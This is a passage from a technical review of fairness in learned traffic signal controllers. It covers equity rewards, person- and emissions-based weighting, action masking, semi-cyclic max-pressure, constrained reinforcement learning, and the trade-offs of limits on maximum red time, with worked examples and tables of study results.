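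Equalising queues can also harm drivers on a naturally quiet road. Suppose seven directions each have queues at half their maximum, and the eighth has one car, a tenth of its maximum. The variance of these fractions is 0.0175. Letting the lone car through empties the eighth queue but raises the variance to 0.027. Holding it until four more cars arrive behind it lowers the variance to zero. The penalty is therefore lowest when drivers on the quiet road wait until their queue is as full as the others. Islam and Li's reward partly offsets this, because each robot vehicle also earns reward for clearing its own queue.

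The generalised Gini function avoids this fault because shortening any queue improves its score, even if the result is less equal. Comparing green time has a similar weakness to comparing queues, since equal green for every phase would give an empty street as much time as a crowded one. The literature review in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* lists a 2025 reward by Jia and Ji that includes the variance of green time across phases.

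### Passengers and pedestrians

These comparisons all count vehicles, and counting people instead changes which movements are quiet. If every main-road car carries one person, a bus with 40 passengers on the side street has a weight of 40, enough for an immediate green at every traffic level in the table of fixed weights. A lone pedestrian has a weight of one, the same as a lone driver.

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* tests a reward of this kind on three intersections along Elgin Street in Melbourne. The penalty counts people in vehicles moving at less than 5 km/h and pedestrians waiting to cross. The signal has four phases in a fixed order, each with at least 10 seconds of green, so nobody can wait forever. The table compares this controller with a fixed plan based on Webster's method and with CMRM, another learned controller. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

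| Period and controller | Delay of all travellers (person-hours) | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak, counting people | 241 | 98 | 77 |
| Off-peak, CMRM | 348 | 156 | 46 |
| Off-peak, fixed plan | 380 | 166 | 317 |
| Rush hour, counting people | 770 | 134 | 72 |
| Rush hour, CMRM | 1,089 | 238 | 57 |
| Rush hour, fixed plan | 1,226 | 311 | 304 |

Counting people gave the lowest total delay of the ten controllers in the study in both periods, and cut pedestrians' waits to about a quarter of those under the fixed plan. But pedestrians still waited longer than under CMRM, and longer than the 50-second limit that some pedestrian research recommends. Adding up delay across all travellers can still favour the larger group, and the researchers think this happened here because people in vehicles far outnumbered people on foot.

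Max-pressure raises a different problem, because pedestrians can cross side by side. Liu, Gayah and Levin (2024), in *A Max Pressure Algorithm for Traffic Signals Considering Pedestrian Queues*, calculate a phase's pressure as

P = Σ c·w (vehicles) + λ · Σ c·w (pedestrians)

where w is the queue difference and c the saturation flow. Suppose a crossing can release two pedestrians per second and a traffic lane half a car. Without λ, four waiting pedestrians would have a pressure of 8, the same as 16 cars. The crossing would then get too much green, and drivers turning left could wait extremely long. Liu, Gayah and Levin therefore set λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.25, the four pedestrians count as much as four cars.

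Their rule also uses a lower saturation flow for right-turning vehicles that must give way to people on the crossing. They prove that it keeps both vehicle and pedestrian queues finite whenever any signal plan could. A lone pedestrian may still wait a long time, for the same reason that a lone car may under ordinary max-pressure. In simulation, the rule reduced delay per person compared with both ordinary max-pressure and a rule that serves pedestrians only after the first has waited a set time.

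### More weight for dirtier vehicles

A controller can also weight vehicles by their emissions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Intelligent Traffic Signal Controls with Optimized CO2 emissions*, Agand, Iskrov and Chen (2023) searched for the weights that produced the least carbon dioxide in simulation. They settled on 3 for heavy vehicles, 2 for buses and 1.05 for cars.

The benefit varied with the traffic and the learning algorithm. With the algorithm used to tune them, the weights cut emissions by 17 percent with a waiting-time reward in the most mixed traffic, but changed emissions by 2 percent or less in two other scenarios. With a different algorithm and a queue reward, the weights increased emissions by 59 percent in one scenario.

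These weights create a perverse incentive, because a vehicle gets through sooner if it pollutes more. Suppose 0.7 cars per second use the main road at the invented intersection. With equal weights, a lone side-street car gets a green at once. If a fifth of the main-road vehicles are heavy, the average weight there is 1.44, and μK rises from 0.875 to 1.26. A heavy vehicle on the side street, with a weight of 3, still gets a green at once, but a car, with a weight of 1.05, has to wait for a second vehicle, which takes five minutes on average. If the weights depended on each vehicle's actual emissions, one option that Agand and colleagues suggest, a company that replaced an old lorry with a clean one could lose priority.

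The controller also has to recognise each type of vehicle. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* notes that one such scheme relies on computer vision for this, and proposes rewarding smooth traffic flow instead.

### Who should choose the weights

In most of these studies, the researchers chose the weights themselves. The Melbourne team set both of theirs to one, Raeis and Leon-Garcia based theirs on average traffic, and Islam and Li relied on preliminary experiments. Agand and colleagues used a search to choose theirs, but only after deciding to minimise carbon dioxide. Each choice determines how much the signal will delay one group to reduce another's delay, which is a matter for a city's elected representatives as much as for its engineers.

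Engineers can make that decision easier by showing what each set of weights would do. Siddique, Li and Cao train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so users can choose them after training. A city could simulate several sets of weights, publish the average and longest wait on each movement under each set, and let the council choose between them.

Designers could also learn the weights from people's judgements, but there is little work on this for traffic signals. Siddique, Li and Cao mention FPbRL, a 2023 method that learns fair policies from preferences without being given the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used comparisons to repair the on-ramp reward, but a program made the judgements instead of people.

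Anyone using such a method would have to decide whose judgements to use. If every driver at the invented intersection chose the rule that saved them time, main-road drivers would outvote side-street drivers by 240 to 1, and the two-car rule would win. A survey that also asked how much each driver minded the wait could give a different result, because each main-road driver would save so little time.

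## Limits on red time and skipped phases

A weight or a rising penalty discourages long waits but doesn't set a maximum. To enforce one, a designer can build a rule into the signal that overrides the controller, whatever it has learned. Alternatively, the designer can add a limit to the training problem. This trains the controller to keep waits short, but it may still exceed the limit.

### Rules the controller cannot break

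The simplest rule is a fixed cycle with a minimum green for every phase, so the controller allocates only the spare time. Al Asif and colleagues describe two max-pressure versions. One divides the spare time in proportion to each phase's pressure, and the other gives all of it to the phase with the highest pressure. Suppose a 100-second cycle has four phases, each with a 7-second minimum green and a 5-second change, leaving 52 spare seconds. If the side street's phase always comes first in the cycle, its red lasts at most 93 seconds, even if it gets none of the spare time.

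A learned controller can be efficient even with a fixed phase order. Alsaqabi's cyclic controller in Kuwait had 34 percent less delay than a rule that set each green time according to the queue, with the same minimum and maximum green times.

An acyclic controller needs a maximum red for the side street, which limits how long a movement can stay red while somebody is waiting. A maximum green is not enough. *CVLight* (2021), a controller for connected vehicles, ends any green that has lasted more than 40 seconds and switches to the phase with the next-highest probability under its policy. If the main road has separate phases for through traffic and left turns, the controller can alternate between them forever and never serve the side street.

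Action masking can enforce a maximum red. The policy gives every phase a probability, and the mask sets the probability of each forbidden phase to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose the policy gives 0.90 to the main road's through phase, 0.08 to its left turns and 0.02 to the side street. A maximum green forbids only the through phase, so the left turns rise to 0.80 and the side street to 0.20. A maximum red forbids both main-road phases once the side street is due a green, so the side street is certain to get it. The mask has to act a few seconds before the limit because the signal needs time to change.

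Many learned controllers already use masks for other purposes. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one to block any switch during a minimum green or a clearance interval. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a mask restricts each controller to the phases that a separate coordination module allows. Adding a maximum red to these systems would require a timer for each movement and one more condition in the mask.

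Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, tested masking in a simulation of an intersection in Lemgo, Germany. Their mask allows only safe changes between phases and forces the controller to leave a phase that has reached its maximum time. They compared it with a safety layer, which lets the controller choose any phase and then overrides forbidden choices. Two of the five controllers trained with the safety layer got stuck on poor policies, while none of the five trained with the mask did. Another version of the mask also blocked changes likely to annoy drivers, such as stopping the main road and then giving it another green before other traffic gets one.

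The table gives averages for the best three controllers of each type. The waits are the longest in each lane or at each crossing, averaged over all lanes or crossings.

| Version | Longest vehicle wait (s) | Longest pedestrian wait (s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 62.2 | 14.1 | −749 |
| Mask with safety rules | 53.3 | 18.7 | −707 |
| Mask with safety and comfort rules | 58.4 | 14.8 | −750 |

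The comfort rules lowered the reward by about 6 percent. With the safety rules alone, drivers' longest waits were 9 seconds shorter than with the safety layer, but pedestrians' were almost 5 seconds longer. The reward weighted a pedestrian's wait a quarter as much as a driver's, and the mask didn't limit either wait.

A designer should train the controller with the maximum red in place. A controller trained without the limit may hold a lone car until the limit forces a green, just as a large group of cars reaches the main-road stop line. If the controller can observe the red timer during training, it can learn to release the car during an earlier gap in main-road traffic.

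### Cyclic and semi-cyclic max-pressure

Robbennolt, Chen and Levin (2022), in *Microsimulation Study Evaluating the Benefits of Cyclic and Non-Cyclic Max-Pressure Control*, measured what such rules cost in ordinary traffic. They also proposed a semi-cyclic rule, which gives green to the phase with the highest pressure unless another phase has gone too long without one. The longest permitted gap, in time steps, is

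T = H × number of phases

where H is a whole number that the designer chooses. With four phases, H = 5 and 15-second steps, every phase gets a green at least every 20 steps, or five minutes. Two phases can't become overdue in the same step, because only one phase is green in each step and so no two phases have waited equally long.

In a small test, 720 vehicles an hour went straight along a main road in each direction, and 36 an hour made each turn onto or off a side street. Under acyclic max-pressure, the side street's pressure was too low to trigger a green light, and drivers there waited a very long time. The semi-cyclic rule limited the first driver's wait to six steps, or 90 seconds. When the turning traffic off the side street was heavy, the acyclic controller already served every phase often enough, so the two rules behaved identically.

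Robbennolt and colleagues then simulated downtown Austin, with 167 signalised intersections, at three levels of traffic. The table shows results for their simplest measure of pressure, with the numbers of waiting vehicles rounded to the nearest ten. The acyclic and semi-cyclic controllers decide every 15 seconds, and the semi-cyclic one has H = 5. The cyclic controller has half as much green time per cycle as the existing fixed-time signals.

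| Vehicles per hour | Travel time, acyclic (s) | Travel time, cyclic (s) | Travel time, semi-cyclic (s) | Vehicles waiting, acyclic | Vehicles waiting, cyclic | Vehicles waiting, semi-cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,272 | 235 | 313 | 234 | 110 | 270 | 100 |
| 28,908 | 250 | 395 | 244 | 180 | 670 | 160 |
| 38,544 | 309 | 443 | 381 | 1,220 | 1,710 | 690 |

At the two lower levels, the semi-cyclic rule avoided all the added travel time of cyclic control. At the highest level, the average travel time under the semi-cyclic rule was 72 seconds longer than under acyclic control, but only about half as many vehicles were waiting. Robbennolt and colleagues explain that the travel times include only vehicles that arrived. Under acyclic control, gridlock was forming, and some vehicles had not arrived after three hours.

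The cyclic controller in this test had two avoidable weaknesses. It had no minimum green, and it calculated all its green times at the end of a cycle, just after the last phase had emptied its queue. That phase therefore got too little green in the next cycle, and some drivers had to wait through two cycles.

Cyclic control also gave green to empty streets. *Performance Evaluation of Modified Cyclic Max-Pressure Controlled Intersections in Realistic Corridors* (Barman and Levin, 2022) reports that, in simulations of seven intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, cyclic control performed better when it could skip phases with no waiting vehicles. According to Al Asif and colleagues, skipping also reduced delay in the worst lane, although the signal changed phase more often and acyclic control generally still had the lowest average delay.

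These rules can weaken the theoretical guarantee that max-pressure keeps queues finite. Al Asif and colleagues report that the guarantee holds only for a smaller range of traffic in one cyclic version with a variable cycle length, and that nobody has proved it for the semi-cyclic rule.

### The price of a maximum wait

At the invented intersection, with 0.8 main-road cars per second, total delay is lowest when the controller waits for a second side-street car. Suppose a new rule turns the side-street light green 120 seconds after the first car arrives there, unless the second comes sooner.

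On average, the second car arrives 300 seconds after the first. If arrivals are random, the chance that the gap exceeds 120 seconds is e^(−120/300), or 0.67, so about two-thirds of drivers who arrive first wait the full 120 seconds. The average wait for the first car is 300 × (1 − 0.67), or about 99 seconds.

After each service, it takes 300 seconds on average for a first car to arrive, and that car then waits 99 seconds. In those 399 seconds, the signal adds 450 vehicle-seconds of delay on the main road and 99 on the side street. The delay added per second is

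(450 + 99) / (300 + 99) = 1.38

compared with 1.25 without the limit. The difference is about 0.126 vehicle-seconds per second. Spread over the 0.803 cars that arrive each second on both roads, it comes to 0.16 seconds per driver. The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

| Limit on the first car's wait | First car's average wait (s) | Delay added per second | Extra delay per driver (s) |
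|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 300 s | 190 | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| 120 s | 99 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| 60 s | 54 | 1.42 | 0.22 |
| 30 s | 29 | 1.46 | 0.26 |
| Immediate green | 0 | 1.50 | 0.31 |

How much a limit on red time increases total delay depends heavily on main-road traffic. Below about 0.73 cars per second, the limit adds no delay because the controller already serves a lone car at once. At 0.95 cars per second, where the best rule waits for four cars, a 120-second limit raises the added delay from 3.28 to 5.43, or about 2.3 seconds more per driver. The true figure would be higher because the main-road queue would not always clear between interruptions.

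If the main road stays over capacity for another half hour, side-street cars would force about four greens in that time. Each green would hold back 15 main-road cars until the queue cleared. Together they would add roughly 40,000 vehicle-seconds of delay, or more than 20 seconds for each driver who gets through. A city could reasonably accept 0.16 seconds and still set a longer limit for the rush hour.

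### Limits the controller learns to respect

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training problem. Besides the reward r, each step now has a cost C, such as the waiting on the side street, and the designer sets a limit c on its expected total:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗ·Cₜ] ≤ c

where E means the average over possible traffic. The usual method turns this into a single objective,

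E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] − λ · (E[Σ γᵗ·Cₜ] − c)

in which λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − c))

where η is a small step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the controller loses more reward for it. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. It works like a fixed weight on the side street, except that the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight.

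Suppose the reward penalises total delay at the invented intersection, and the designer limits the average side-street wait to 60 seconds. Each second of waiting on the side street then has a weight of 1 + λ in the penalty, where λ rises while the average wait is above the limit and falls while it is below. When λ is zero, the controller waits for a second car and the average wait is 150 seconds, so λ rises. Once λ reaches 0.5, the side street has a weight of 1.5 and the controller serves every car immediately. The average wait drops to zero, so λ falls and the controller goes back to waiting for a second car.

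Training may settle on a mixture in which 60 percent of side-street cars get an immediate green and 40 percent come under the two-car rule. The average wait is then 0.4 × 150 = 60 seconds, which exactly meets the limit. But half of the drivers under the two-car rule, or one in five side-street drivers, still wait five minutes on average. These waits are far too long, but the limit allows them because drivers who don't wait at all bring the average down.

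Quiet hours can offset busy ones in the same way. The multiplier normally stops changing when training ends, so it doesn't rise again each rush hour. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a method that replaces the single multiplier λ with a function of the current state. For a signal, the multiplier could depend on the traffic and on how long the first car has waited. The method still limits only a predicted average cost from each state.

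### Three limits in MAPPO-LCE

*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (Satheesh and Powell, 2025) applies a Lagrange multiplier to networks of signals. Its algorithm, MAPPO-LCE, trains the controllers under one of three limits or all three together.

| Limit | What it counts | Maximum | Neglect it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreenTime | Time steps for which a light has been green | 40 | Alternating between busy phases |
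| PhaseSkip | Phase changes in a row that pass over a phase | 16 | Staying in one phase |
| GreenSkip | Phase changes in a row that pass over a light | 4 | Staying in one phase |

Even with all the limits in place, a movement could stay red for about 33 minutes. A time step covers 10 seconds, so a light can stay green for 400 seconds. Four skips allow five other phases to run between two greens for the same light, which gives a red time of 5 × 400 = 2,000 seconds.

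The cost is the share of lights (or phases, for PhaseSkip) that break the limit, averaged over all intersections. With 12 lights at each of 48 intersections, one left turn that breaks the limit adds 1/576 to the cost, or 0.17 percentage points. The cost doesn't depend on how far past the limit a light or phase is, so the fiftieth skip in a row adds no more than the fifth.

An earlier algorithm adjusted λ using an estimate of how much worse each action was than the average action. That estimate becomes accurate slowly, so λ can move the wrong way early in training. Satheesh and Powell added a cost estimator, a small neural network that learns to predict the cost directly from the traffic and the chosen phases. Their algorithm raises λ when the predicted cost exceeds the limit, which they set to zero.

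The tests of MAPPO-LCE used an hour of simulated traffic based on data from each of three cities. Hangzhou had 16 intersections and 2,983 vehicles, Jinan had 12 intersections and 6,295 vehicles, and New York had 48 intersections and 2,824 vehicles. The three rival algorithms, IPPO, MAPPO and QTRAN, subtracted a fixed 0.2 times the cost from their reward. The table shows how MAPPO-LCE compared with them, averaged over the cities and the three limits, which were applied one at a time.

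| Compared with | Reward | Vehicles that finished their trips | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 10.3% higher | 4.3% more | 2.7% lower |
| MAPPO | 12.6% higher | 32.9% more | 14.2% lower |
| QTRAN | 13.1% higher | 32.7% more | 16.1% lower |

MAPPO-LCE also had the lowest violation rate in almost every combination of city and limit. Under MAPPO and QTRAN, violations of the two skip limits increased during training, and IPPO often violated GreenSkip. With all three limits applied at once, MAPPO-LCE's lead over IPPO in reward shrank to 0.2 percent. IPPO got slightly more vehicles through but violated the limits more often, except in Hangzhou, where the two were close. Satheesh and Powell plot violation rates during training but do not report any driver's longest wait.

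The adjustable multiplier may have contributed less to the improvement in the table than it appears to. MAPPO trained with a learning rate ten times that of MAPPO-LCE, while IPPO, which had the same learning rate as MAPPO-LCE, came much closer to it on delay. The multiplier started at 0.01 and had a step size of 0.0001. With one update per episode and a cost of at most 1, it could reach only about 0.15 in the roughly 1,400 training episodes, below the fixed multiplier of 0.2 used for the other algorithms.

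### Fewer violations, but no guarantee

*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Chandra, Navneet and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit closer to a maximum red. Its controller must keep the expected longest wait at or below 120 seconds, and must also meet limits on average queues and throughput. The controller learns a model that predicts how traffic will respond to each action, and a Lyapunov function, whose value grows as traffic moves away from an uncongested state. It favours actions that the model predicts will reduce that value.

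The controller was tested on a simulated grid of 16 intersections. The table shows the share of episodes in which each method stayed within all three limits.

| Method | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 58% |
| Ordinary learning (PPO) | 69% |
| Max-pressure | 72% |
| Learning with a Lagrange multiplier (SAC-Lagrangian) | 79% |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | 82% |
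| Learned model with constraints (LAMBDA) | 86% |
| New controller | 95.2% |

Without the Lyapunov condition, the new controller earned slightly more reward, but the share of episodes without a violation fell to 71 percent. With the condition, about one episode in 21 still broke a limit, which would be roughly one violation a day somewhere on the grid if each episode lasted an hour. Chandra and colleagues prove a bound on the expected long-run violation that holds if the learned model is accurate enough, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular driver will get a green light.

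A designer can combine the two methods by training the controller to keep waits well below 120 seconds and adding a mask that forces a green at 120 seconds. In most cases, the controller then chooses a good moment for the green before the mask is needed.

### Where limits fail

A signal with four phases, 7-second minimum greens and 5-second changes can return to any phase after 3 × 7 + 4 × 5 = 41 seconds of red, however heavy the traffic, so it can always meet a maximum red longer than that. It cannot always meet a limit on every driver's total wait, because some queue must grow when demand exceeds capacity. If a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit that the signal cannot meet, the multiplier keeps rising for as long as training continues, until the original reward hardly matters. If both roads have such limits, both multipliers rise, and the balance between them determines which road waits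 longer.

A maximum red time may help only the front of the queue, even if the signal never exceeds it. In the earlier rush-hour example, 0.15 cars per second arrive on the side street, or 18 every 120 seconds. A minimum green of 7 seconds releases two of them. A driver who joins behind 20 others needs the eleventh green and waits about 20 minutes, although the light never stays red for more than two minutes. The forced green would have to last 39 seconds to serve all 18 cars in one lane, which would delay the main road much more. A useful rule therefore also sets how much of the queue each forced green must clear.

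The opposite mistake is to give a green when no one is waiting. Suppose the invented side street gets a green every 120 seconds, whether or not a car is there. Two-thirds of those greens come when the street is empty. The interruptions add 450/120 = 3.75 vehicle-seconds of delay per second and the side-street waits add about 0.2, for a total of 3.95. The rule that starts its timer when a car arrives adds 1.38, so the fixed schedule adds about 3.2 seconds more delay per driver. The semi-cyclic rule has the same weakness because it counts the time since a phase's last green, whether or not anyone is waiting.

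If the timer starts when a car arrives, the rule depends on detectors, as actuated control does. A detector that is stuck on gives the side street a green about every two minutes all day, and a car that the detector misses never starts the timer. Alsaqabi lists sensor failures among the conditions the Kuwait study did not test.

A second, slower timer can protect drivers whom the detector misses. At the invented intersection, forcing a green whenever 15 minutes have passed without one adds only about 0.07 seconds of delay per driver beyond what the 120-second limit adds. Such a driver could still wait up to 15 minutes. Once the controller has identified a failed detector, it can do better by switching to a fixed cycle until someone repairs the detector.
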